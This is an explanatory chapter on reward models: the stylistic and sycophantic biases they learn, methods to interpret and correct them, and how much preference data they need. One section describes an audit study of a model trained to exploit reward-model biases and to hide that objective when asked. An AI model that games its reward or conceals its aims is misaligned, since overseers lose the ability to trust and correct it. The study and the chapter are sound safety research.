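To find out which features a reward model responds to, researchers change one feature of an answer and keep the rest as similar as they can. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers to 100 questions, one with more of the feature than the other. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models scored it.

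The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of the pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Disagreement was lowest for lists, at about 15%, because people favored lists about as much as the reward models did. A reward model's strong preference for a surface feature is therefore not always an error.

Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote pairs of answers to isolate five features, including jargon and lists. On these pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, so people slightly disliked the features while the reward model favoured them. To find the cause, the researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from the public dataset on which all four reward models had been trained. When only one of the two answers used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. For lists,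 the figure was 65.5%. Annotators may have chosen those answers for other reasons, but a network could still use jargon to predict their choices. The rewritten pairs were artificial and covered only single questions in English, so the figures may differ for ordinary conversations.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, isolated the effect of formatting by comparing answers with identical wording, once in Markdown and once as plain text. In each of six reward models, they identified ten internal features that responded to the Markdown. Switching these features off raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether style misleads a reward model. Formatting had therefore caused some of the models' mistakes.

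Researchers can test reward models without human judges by using questions with known answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests five reward models this way, four of them among the best available. To measure the effect of length, it compares an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem, about 180 words long, first with a correct solution of similar length and then with a version of the correct solution padded to about 480 words. An older reward model, built on a network called DeBERTa, did no better than chance on the unpadded solutions but usually chose the correct one when it was padded. Padding the correct solution made several of the newer models more likely to choose the incorrect one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and had apparently overcorrected. Someone who knew that reward models tend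 to favour long answers would therefore have wrongly predicted how padding affected these models.

The researchers also added a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the phrase than with it. When the correct answer contained the phrase, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. InstructGPT's reward model, by contrast, had probably learned to favour hedging.

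To test agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model got right when the user made no suggestion, then added the user's answer to each question. An ideal model would always side with the user when the user was right and never when the user was wrong.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong user | Sided with a correct user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
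| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The three Skywork models had the same training procedure but started from different language models, and they favored answers that agreed with a wrong user in 24% to 43% of cases. AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B both started from Llama 3.1 8B but had different preference training, and their rates were 58% and 31%. The starting model and the preference training both seem to affect the rate, so a developer could not predict it from the preference data alone.

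### Preferences from the pretrained network

A reward model begins as a language model and keeps some of that model's leanings. Christian and colleagues had reward models score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

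To see whether this pattern was general, they tested ten leading reward models with 54 such prompts, using words that psychologists had already sorted into *agency* words, which concern individual achievement (such as "success" and "skills"), and *communion* words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models. Before any reward training, the original language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

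Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small versions of Gemma and Llama, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two shrank for about the first third of training, then stopped shrinking. In runs with other amounts of data, the two became close after roughly 100,000 comparisons. Models based on Qwen still differed from both after roughly that many. These results concern one-word answers to abstract questions, so they don't show how much the leaning affects the score of a full answer to a practical question.

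Trained policies provide similar evidence. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, gave language models situations such as commenting on someone's bad cake, and estimated how much weight each model put on being informative and on being kind. They trained eight policies, one for each combination of two starting models, two preference datasets and two training methods. The starting model appeared to have a larger lasting effect than the dataset or the method, but this result is only suggestive because the study tested just two options for each.

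A reward model probably keeps the leanings it inherited from its base model where the comparisons provide little evidence against them. Annotators who compare recipes and summaries rarely choose between love and freedom. Reading every label in the dataset would therefore not reveal the model's preference between the two, because the labels do not contain it.

### What a pooled score means

Even if a reward model fitted its labels perfectly, its scores could fail to match any annotator's preferences. Suppose half the annotators prefer short answers to medium ones and medium ones to long ones, while the other half have the opposite order. The labels for each pair then split 50 to 50, so the best-fitting reward model gives all three answers the same score, even though every annotator has a firm preference about length.

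Unequal splits are just as ambiguous. If people choose answer A over answer B 70% of the time, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is 0.85. That same gap could mean that everyone leans slightly towards A and would choose it seven times out of ten, or that seven people in ten would always choose A and the other three never would. Training a policy to give answer A would moderately please most people in the first case, but would let down three in ten people every time in the second. The gap also depends on who did the labelling. In the second case, if the people who prefer A had labelled twice as many pairs, nobody's preferences would be different, but A's share would rise from 70% to 82% and the gap from 0.85 to 1.54.

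*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) treats the question of whose preferences RLHF should follow as part of *social choice*, economists' term for the study of how to combine conflicting preferences. In a reward model, the mix of annotators in the data implicitly determines the answer. Human test results can also leave it unclear whose preferences they reflect. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, which could mean that most people didn't mind flattery or that some liked it and others hated it.

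### Is the network to blame, or the data?

One could argue that reward models are hard to interpret only because developers store the reward in a neural network, not because they fit it to preference data. Before deep learning, researchers fitted rewards to preferences as weighted sums of hand-coded features, and anyone could read the weights. The length and accuracy rewards in the example above each fit in one line. Preference data can therefore produce a readable reward, though these examples don't show whether it can do so for harder tasks.

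Writing the reward as readable code would not reveal what the annotators meant, because the four comparisons fit "one point per 50 words" and "one point per correct answer" equally well. Someone would also have to decide which features the code can use. Word counts are easy to program, but an "accuracy" feature needs something that can check facts, and for open-ended questions that is likely to be another neural network.

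Both arguments are right, because they concern different problems. It is hard to tell which reward a neural network has learned by inspecting it, and the comparisons don't settle which reward people wanted. Representing the reward as a program solves only the first problem, but it still helps developers spot mistakes. If a program fitted to the four comparisons were "one point per 50 words", a developer would see the mistake at once. If a neural network had learned the same rule, nobody would notice until they tested it on a short, correct answer.

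"Uninterpretable" is also too strong a word for a neural reward model, because researchers can test what it rewards. They found the preferences for jargon, confidence and agreement by comparing scores on carefully chosen inputs, and they could repeat each test as often as they liked. Such tests can only confirm or rule out a criterion that someone has already thought of, so they cannot produce a complete list. A developer who removes one known bias can also easily introduce another, as with the preference for concise wrong answers over padded correct ones.

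## How far can a trained reward model be explained or corrected?

Researchers have looked for criteria that nobody has thought to test for by building reward models whose scores break down into named parts, and by training language models to propose testable explanations. They have also edited trained networks to reduce the effect of a known bias. These methods have found and reduced many faults, but none has yet produced a list of criteria that a person could use to predict a neural reward model's scores.

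### Separate scores for named qualities

A *multi-objective reward model* scores an answer on several qualities, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and then combines the scores into one reward:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_i g_i(x)\,s_i(x,y).$$

Here $s_i$ is the score for one quality and $g_i$ is its weight, which can depend on the prompt. ArmoRM, which Haoxiang Wang and others released in 2024, works this way. Its developers took a trained reward model and fitted a new layer to numerical ratings of each quality.

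Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.7 and conciseness a weight of 0.3. An answer that scores 4 for correctness and 2 for conciseness gets 3.4 overall, while one that scores 3 and 5 gets 3.6. A developer can see that the second answer scored higher because it was more concise, even though it was less correct, and can decide whether that is the right tradeoff.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes two drawbacks of this design. First, having annotators rate every quality costs far more than having them choose the better answer, and their ratings are more subjective. Second, the score for each quality still comes from an opaque network, so the developer can see that an answer got 4 for correctness but not why.

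Scoring named qualities does not remove hidden biases either. Sun and colleagues used RM-Bench to test URM and QRM, two models that combine attribute scores. URM chose the correct answer 83.9% of the time when that answer had the better formatting, but only 53.7% of the time when the wrong answer did. QRM's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 47.5%, almost the same drop as for an ordinary Skywork reward model. URM and QRM both started from Skywork models and may have inherited the bias, but their attribute scores did not correct it.

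### A score made of features

Zhang and colleagues' own model, SARM, breaks down the score without needing ratings. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from that list. Because so few entries can be active at once, training encourages each one to represent a single recurring thing, such as computer code or insults. These entries are called *features*. For a hidden state $h$, the calculation is

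$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b.$$

The first step multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a table of learned weights and keeps only the $K$ largest results. The second step uses these to rebuild the hidden state as $\hat h$, and training reduces the squared difference between $\hat h$ and $h$. In the SARM built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, and the first step produces a list of 65,536, of which at most 192 are active.

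Zhang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on about 50 million passages of general text, using hidden states from halfway through the Llama model. They took these at the ends of sentences, where the hidden state should reflect the meaning of a whole sentence and not just a single word. They then discarded the later half of the Llama model and attached a layer that gives each feature a weight $w_i$, so that

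$$r(x,y)=\sum_i z_i\,w_i.$$

They trained this model on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, keeping the autoencoder fixed. Finally, GPT-4o read passages that activated each feature and wrote a label for it.

The weights and labels below are real, but the activations are invented for illustration.

| Feature | Weight (ten-thousandths) | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
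| Calculations and programming | +8.01 | 3 | +24.03 |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 | 1 | +7.06 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 | 2 | −17.54 |
| **Score** | | | **+13.55** |

A developer who thinks the penalty for harmful advice is too small can double its weight, which lowers this answer's score to −3.99. Answers that don't activate the feature keep the same score. When Zhang and colleagues made a similar change to a feature linked to safety, the scores of good answers to safety prompts rose, while other scores hardly changed.

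The readable design did not reduce overall accuracy at this size. SARM scored 73.6 on *RewardBench 2*, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, a standard reward model, although SARM was slightly worse on factual accuracy and safety. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. Versions built from a smaller Llama model scored 62.5 and 64.2, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare them with a standard model of similar size, so it is unclear whether the design reduces accuracy for smaller models.

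The labels are much less reliable than the sum. The "ethical considerations" feature also responds to a stock closing line that invites further questions, so SARM may be rewarding polite endings as well as ethics. The feature labelled "derogatory and offensive" responds to advice about living frugally and using aliases. Sun and colleagues found a similar problem in another autoencoder. One feature was automatically labelled as references to data structures and functions in programming, but the passages that activated it most strongly show that it responds to Markdown's bold and italic markers.

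Even a correct label may leave out what a developer needs to know. A positive weight on "calculations and programming" shows that SARM rewards technical content, but not whether it checks the calculations. A person also cannot work out the score of a new answer from the labels and weights alone, because half of a language model is still used to determine which features are active.

### Critiques written before the score

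A generative reward model writes a critique of an answer before giving its verdict. The critique explains the verdict only if the verdict depends on it. Judging answers this way can be accurate. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, scored 72.3 on *RewardBench 2*, slightly above Skywork-Llama-8B.

In *R-Align*, checking critiques improved predictions of how well a trained policy would perform, which suggests that critiques contain useful information. But a judge could write a sound critique after choosing the answer for some other reason, so this result doesn't show that critiques explain the judge's choices.

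A judge with position bias may pick an answer because of its position but praise its accuracy. The critique may then be true but leave out the reason for the choice. To test whether a critique gives the real reason, a developer would have to change the feature it mentions, in this case the answer's accuracy, and see whether the verdict changes too.

### Testing explanations by editing answers

Researchers can apply this check to any reward model by making a *counterfactual edit*, which changes one behaviour in an answer. Contrastive Explanations, a method that Jiang and others proposed in 2024, makes these edits using a fixed list of attributes. It cannot find behaviours that are not on the list, and it needs new edits for every pair of answers it explains.

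He and colleagues built RewardExplainer to avoid both problems. They trained a language model to read two answers, knowing which scored higher, and describe what the reward model had favoured. It first learned to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. It then proposed several explanations for each new pair, and another language model tested each explanation by adding the behaviour it described to the lower-scoring answer and removing that behaviour from the higher-scoring one. They then used DPO to train the explainer to prefer explanations that passed this test to those that failed.

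Training on the edit results raised the explainers' success rate. On 300 new pairs for each reward model, it was 25% to 40% after imitation alone and 38% to 48% after this further training. Contrastive Explanations passed both tests only 19% to 23% of the time.

The explanations were much better at predicting which answer had scored higher, with 82% to 92% accuracy. This test is easier because a correct prediction can be based on a real difference between the two answers, such as their length, that had no effect on the score.

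RewardExplainer can also suggest biases that nobody listed beforehand. He and colleagues applied it to 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, kept the explanations supported by edits and grouped similar ones. This produced six possible faults:

- padding an answer with repetition
- using polished or technical language
- repeating details from the user's question
- adding uses or topics the user did not ask about
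- sounding more decisive than the evidence justifies
- giving precise-looking ranges of uncertainty

Some of these behaviours can be desirable. Giving an uncertainty range is useful if the range is accurate, and repeating a user's details can show that the answer took them into account. The edits can show that a reward model favours a behaviour, but people still have to decide whether it should. In this study, a language model did much of that judging.

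### Reconstructing a reward from a trained policy

Sometimes researchers have a trained language model but not the reward model used to train it. Joselowitz and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to look for a reward that would explain the text written by models trained to avoid toxic language. The best reconstruction predicted human preferences with more than 80% accuracy, and new models trained on reconstructed rewards avoided toxic language about as well as the originals.

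But they found that different rewards could explain the same behaviour, as Skalse and colleagues' theory predicts. A reconstruction can therefore give the right answers in familiar cases without matching the original reward. The reconstructed reward was also unreadable because its features had no names. Toxicity is a fairly narrow target, and the method would be harder to apply to a reward that covers everything people want from a chatbot.

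### Suppressing features that respond to formatting

Developers can sometimes correct a bias without fully explaining the reward. Sun and colleagues compared 500 matched pairs of answers and chose ten features that were consistently more active for the Markdown version. When the reward model scores an answer, their method, SteerRM, sets these features to zero and rebuilds the hidden state from the rest, without changing the model's weights.

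The researchers used public autoencoders trained on an ordinary Llama model, which reconstructed the reward models' hidden states well only in the first ten layers. This was enough for formatting, because most of the relevant features were in the second to fourth layers. The limit may be a bigger problem for biases that depend on the meaning of an answer, which the network computes in later layers.

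SteerRM also corrected a simple politeness bias. On 200 mathematics and coding questions, adding phrases like "glad to help" to wrong answers lowered a Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Suppressing features linked to politeness raised it to 66.0%.

A simpler correction, which subtracts the average difference between the hidden states of Markdown and plain-text answers, replaced the Skywork model's bias towards Markdown with a strong bias against it. The model's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5% when the wrong answer had the better formatting, but fell from 88.9% to 20.8% when the correct answer did.

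Features chosen for one reward model may not suit another, even one built on the same Llama network. When Sun and colleagues applied the features chosen for the Skywork model to a reward model called Tulu, Tulu's overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%. Features chosen for Tulu itself raised its accuracy to 68.1%.

### Changing the weights of the final layer

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) covers more biases, including length, confidence and sycophancy, and changes only the weights that turn the hidden state into a score. It trains a small autoencoder with one output reserved for each of seven attributes. The autoencoder learns length, for example, from differences in word count between real answers, and from answers that were deliberately lengthened or shortened.

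The method then finds the direction $C$ in which the hidden state tends to move as the attribute increases. If $w$ is the list of weights in the final layer, the corrected list is

$$w'=w-\lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, with weights $w=(3,1)$, and padding an answer raises both numbers by 1, so $C=(1,1)$. Padding then adds 4 to the score. A correction with $\lambda=1$ changes the weights to $(1,-1)$, and padding adds nothing. With $\lambda=0.5$, the weights become $(2,0)$ and padding adds 2.

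The same example shows why a correction can make the reward model less accurate. Suppose fixing a factual error in a response raises only the first number by 1. This fix raises the original score by 3 but the fully corrected score by only 1, because factual accuracy and padding partly share a direction. Liu and colleagues therefore try several correction strengths for each attribute and keep the one that changes scores most without reducing the model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by more than 2 percentage points.

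For each new set of answers, BiasReducer estimates which attributes affect the scores most and combines up to four corrections. It needs the answers and their scores, but not people's preferences. Choosing corrections for each set matters because the same correction can have very different effects. On RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, the sycophancy correction raised one reward model's accuracy by 11 points and lowered another's by 0.7.

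A sycophancy correction helps surprisingly much on a test of style, probably because the direction called "sycophancy" also contains other traits that often occur with it. The reserved outputs had an average correlation of only 0.55 with the attributes they were supposed to track, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary autoencoder.

Finding a feature that tracks an attribute also isn't enough to correct the score. When Liu and colleagues used the autoencoder's own direction for each attribute, accuracy on their three tests rose by about half a point, compared with 6 to 16 points for a single correction with $C$.

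### What the corrections cost

To correct reward models, He and colleagues trained them further. They took existing comparisons, added one of the six suspected faults to the rejected answer and trained the model to keep preferring the other answer. The table compares this method with SteerRM and BiasReducer, with all changes in percentage points.

| Correction | Change on tests of bias | Change on other comparisons |
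|---|---|---|
| SteerRM, average of six models | +7.3 when the wrong answer has better formatting | −1.0 when formatting is equal; −5.1 when the correct answer has better formatting |
| BiasReducer, average of five models | +8.3 when the wrong answer has a more elaborate style | Loss limited to 2.0 on held-out comparisons |
| Further training, FsfairX | +7.6 on RewardHackBench | +1.7 on JudgeBench |
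| Further training, RM-Mistral-7B | +8.5 on RewardHackBench | −1.3 on JudgeBench |
| Further training, Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | +1.0 on RewardHackBench | −0.4 on JudgeBench |

SteerRM's loss of 5.1 points is partly a sign that it works, because the bias had been helping the models choose the correct answer on those pairs. The loss of 1.0 point on equally formatted answers is a better measure of the damage. The correction is also far from complete. The models had been about 42 points more accurate when style favoured the correct answer than when it favoured the wrong one, and the gap was still about 30 points afterwards. Some of the remaining gap may come from length and other aspects of style that SteerRM did not target.

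BiasReducer's largest gain was on 1,000 pairs from a public chatbot comparison site. In every pair, people had preferred the shorter answer, and the other was at least 30% longer with at least as much Markdown. Average accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, so the corrected models did about as well as guessing. A model that simply favoured short answers would score almost perfectly on this test. Liu and colleagues report no results on a general benchmark, which would help to show whether the corrections go too far. This is a real risk, because the developers of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had apparently overcorrected for length.

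Some of the benefit of He and colleagues' method came from extra training of any kind. Models trained on the same number of ordinary comparisons made 60% to 70% of the same gains on RewardHackBench. The targeted data had a clearer advantage on JudgeBiasBench, another test of bias, where it improved FsfairX by 7.8 points, compared with 2.5 for ordinary data. It made little difference to the Skywork model on that test.

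The most useful evidence comes from policies trained with a corrected reward model, because a small remaining bias could grow during training. Liu and colleagues trained two small language models with the original RM-Mistral-7B and with a version corrected by BiasReducer. Claude Sonnet 5 judged their answers to 100 new prompts. The correction reduced the share of unnecessarily long answers from 74% to 58% for one policy and from 70% to 55% for the other. Sycophantic answers fell from 8% to 4% and from 11% to 3%. Answer quality rose slightly for one policy and stayed the same for the other. The test used only one reward model and fairly short training runs, but it suggests that an incomplete correction can help.

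### An audit for a hidden objective

These corrections work on biases that someone has already identified. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, tested whether investigators could find a problem without knowing what to look for. The model in the study was a policy rather than a reward model, but its hidden objective was to exploit the biases of reward models.

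The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. It also began to exploit others that had appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

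Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations designed to draw out the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

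Four teams are too few to show exactly which kind of access mattered. The training data were also unusually helpful because, unlike ordinary preference data, they included documents that described the biases in plain words.

The audit also had a known solution, so the researchers could tell when a team had succeeded. With an ordinary reward model, someone who finds one fault still knows little about how many others remain. A complete explanation of a reward model would let a person predict its scores for new answers from stated criteria. SARM comes closest, because its sum includes everything that contributes to a score, but a person still needs the network to find out which features are active. For now, these tools can find particular faults and often reduce them, but they cannot show that a reward model has no others.

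## How much preference data does a reward model need?

Published reward models have learned from as few as 700 comparisons, for a single simulated robot task, and as many as 26 million, for scoring chatbot answers on almost any subject. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because people checked fewer than 2% of the 26 million.

### What counts as one piece of data

The size of a dataset can mean its number of prompts, rankings, pairs or human judgements. When an InstructGPT annotator ranked nine answers to a prompt, that one ranking produced 36 pairs.

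Counting pairs overstates how much information a ranking provides. Nine answers form 36 pairs, and 36 unrelated choices could provide up to 36 bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. But nine answers have only 362,880 possible orders, so picking out one order takes $\log_2 362{,}880 \approx 18.5$ bits. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that splitting rankings into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, uses the data less efficiently than fitting the reward to whole rankings. The estimated reward still approaches the true one as the data grow, but it varies more from sample to sample.

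A pair can also reflect many human judgements, or none. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) built about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. It paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as preferred. Many users may have voted on each answer, but nobody had to choose between the two. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used language models and other reward models to check most of its 26 million pairs.

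The time people spend on each label also varies. Christiano and colleagues' contractors usually took three to five seconds to compare two clips, so 700 comparisons took roughly 35 to 58 minutes. Liu and colleagues' annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair. Christiano's team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the closest earlier work but used less than ten times as much human time, because people compared short clips instead of whole trajectories.

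### How large the datasets are

| Project | Year | What was compared | Who chose | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robot tasks | 2017 | Clips of 1–2 seconds | Contractors | 700 comparisons per task |
| Christiano and colleagues, backflip | 2017 | Clips of 1–2 seconds | People | 900 comparisons |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | Paid labellers | 64,832 comparisons |
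| Constitutional AI, helpfulness | 2022 | Chatbot answers | Crowdworkers | 135,296 comparisons |
| Constitutional AI, harmlessness | 2022 | Chatbot answers | A language model | 182,831 pairs |
| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | Chatbot answers | Trained annotators | About 7,000 pairs |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 2025 | Chatbot answers | People and language models | 82,000 pairs |
| WorldPM | 2025 | Forum answers | Forum users, by voting | About 15 million pairs |
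| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 2025 | Chatbot answers | People, language models and reward models | 26 million pairs |

The robot tasks needed little data partly because their true rewards were simple, each at most a quadratic function of quantities like distance, position and speed. The backflip had no such formula, but it was a single movement by a single body. The researchers also collected comparisons throughout training, so people judged the kinds of movement the policy was currently making. A chatbot's reward model, by contrast, has to score recipes, computer code and advice about bereavement, and people want different things from each.

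### How much one comparison can teach

A rough calculation shows why language datasets have to be large. In the summary project, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on about 73% of pairs. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer, that each person gets it wrong with the same probability $e$, and that their mistakes are independent. Two people then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

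$$(1-e)^2+e^2=0.73,\qquad e=\frac{1-\sqrt{2\times0.73-1}}{2}=0.16.$$

If both answers were equally likely to be the better one beforehand, a label from someone who errs 16% of the time provides

$$1+e\log_2 e+(1-e)\log_2(1-e)=0.36\text{ bits}.$$

All 64,832 comparisons would then contain at most about 23,600 bits, or just under 3 kilobytes, the size of a plain text file of about 500 words. The reward models had 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters, so nearly everything they had learned about language must have come from their earlier training on text.

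The figure of 0.36 depends on the assumption that every pair is equally hard. If people were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would also agree 73% of the time. A label would then provide one bit on a clear pair and nothing on a split one, or 0.46 bits on average. Shared biases would lower the figure, because two annotators who both favour long answers agree more often without their labels providing any more information about quality.

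A label also provides less information when the reward model can already predict it. If the model assigns a 90% probability to answer A being better, a label from the same annotator provides only 0.14 bits. Each new comparison of a familiar kind therefore adds less information than the one before.

### An error bound for a simple reward

Zhu and colleagues analysed a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Let $\theta^*$ be the true weights and $\hat\theta$ the weights that best fit $n$ comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

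$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gap over the training pairs. The constant $C$ does not depend on the number of comparisons. When $d$ is large, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons, and a reward with twice as many features needs twice as many comparisons to reach the same error.

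With 10 hand-coded features and 700 comparisons, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.12. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 numbers in its hidden state, so a reward that gave each one a weight would need about 287,000 comparisons to reach the same value. This estimate is rough, because the constant may differ between the two cases and many of the 4,096 numbers probably rise and fall together.

The bound also assumes that the features stay fixed and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. Developers normally train all of a reward model's network, so the features change.

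A small error on the training pairs does not guarantee a good policy. For any number of comparisons above one, Zhu and colleagues constructed cases in which a policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average. As in overoptimisation, this happens because the model overrates some answers that the data rarely cover. In theory, lowering the scores of poorly covered answers makes the policy's shortfall shrink at the same $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate, provided the data cover good answers well enough. The KL penalty is a rough version of this idea.

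Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a formula fitted to real reward models. For comparisons of helpfulness, accuracy was roughly

$$0.72+0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}}+0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of comparisons. If these are natural logarithms, doubling the data adds about 1 percentage point of accuracy. If they are base 10, it adds about half a point. In either case, doubling the data helps about twice as much as doubling the size of the model. The formula doesn't hold everywhere. On the data from the summary project, accuracy changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple formula fitted.

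### What fifteen million forum votes taught

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether reward models keep improving with more data, as language models do. They could not pay people for millions of comparisons, so they used votes from public forums. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The model trained on Stack Exchange scored 84.4% on RewardBench, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora, so the source of the pairs made a large difference even when their number was the same. Pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%, which suggests that preferences learned from a narrow subject can apply elsewhere.

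They then trained models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on the 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, using each pair once. The effect of more data depended on the test:

- On answers with planted errors or answers that were well written but off topic, models of every size kept improving.
- On questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, the largest model improved steadily. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two tests and got worse on some harder ones, and the smallest did not improve on any.
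- On tests of what people or GPT-4 happened to prefer, no model improved steadily with more data.

Accuracy improved mostly because the model relied less on answer length. Early in training, it chose correctly on 82% of the held-out pairs in which users preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. With more data, accuracy on the first group stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. Favouring long answers fits most of the data, and a model needs many of the rarer exceptions to learn what else people value.

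The 72-billion-parameter model's loss dropped suddenly after it had trained on about 12.6 million preference pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences, but they base this on the shape of one training curve.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 used 40 million pairs

Liu and colleagues suspected that public preference data were plentiful but low in quality. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contained prompts or answers written by language models, and over 95% were in English. They kept 26 million pairs after two stages of checking.

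For each pair in the first stage, a language model described the task, classified the question by whether it had an objective answer and how controversial it was, and wrote a short guide to judging the answers. Human annotators used this guide to decide which answer was better. They had to look up factual claims in a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision.

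These human labels served as a test set for a reward model trained on labels from language models. Wherever the reward model did badly, the team searched for similar pairs to label next. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the answer people had chosen, the number of similar pairs was

$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5,\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5,\end{cases}$$

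where $\lceil\;\rceil$ means rounding up. A pair that the model got wrong led to eight more, and a pair that it got right with a probability of 0.7 led to three. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. The team repeated the process eight times and accumulated about a million pairs.

In the second stage, which involved no people, the team trained a "gold" reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. They kept a pair from the remaining pool only if its original label matched the gold model's choice and also matched either the language models' verdict or the choice of the best reward model from the first stage. People who checked a sample of these decisions agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and with 92% of those it had reversed.

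Fewer than 20 annotators worked on Liu and colleagues' project for roughly nine months, producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. At that pace, they would have produced about 80,000 to 120,000 labels, well below the maximum of 500,000 human-checked pairs that Liu and colleagues give. The researchers advise other developers that around 100,000 carefully chosen human labels should be enough to start such a process.

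The team trained eight reward models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The table shows their average scores on seven benchmarks, next to those of the best earlier open model.

| Reward model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1 (earlier) | 70 billion | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 8 billion | 79.3 |
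| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 85.8 |
| The same, with reversed pairs added | 8 billion | 88.6 |

Better data made up for a model being about 40 times smaller. The starting model still mattered, since Llama scored 6.5 points higher than a Qwen3 model of the same size trained on the same pairs. The last row shows the result of adding pairs from the 14 million rejects, with their labels reversed.

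Benchmark scores are poor predictors of the trained policy's quality, so the results of reinforcement learning are more informative. After supervised fine-tuning, a Llama policy averaged 33.2 on four tests of chatbot quality. Training it against an older Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters raised the average to 34.4, while training it against the new 8-billion-parameter model instead raised the average to 40.9.

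### Was it the quantity or the checking?

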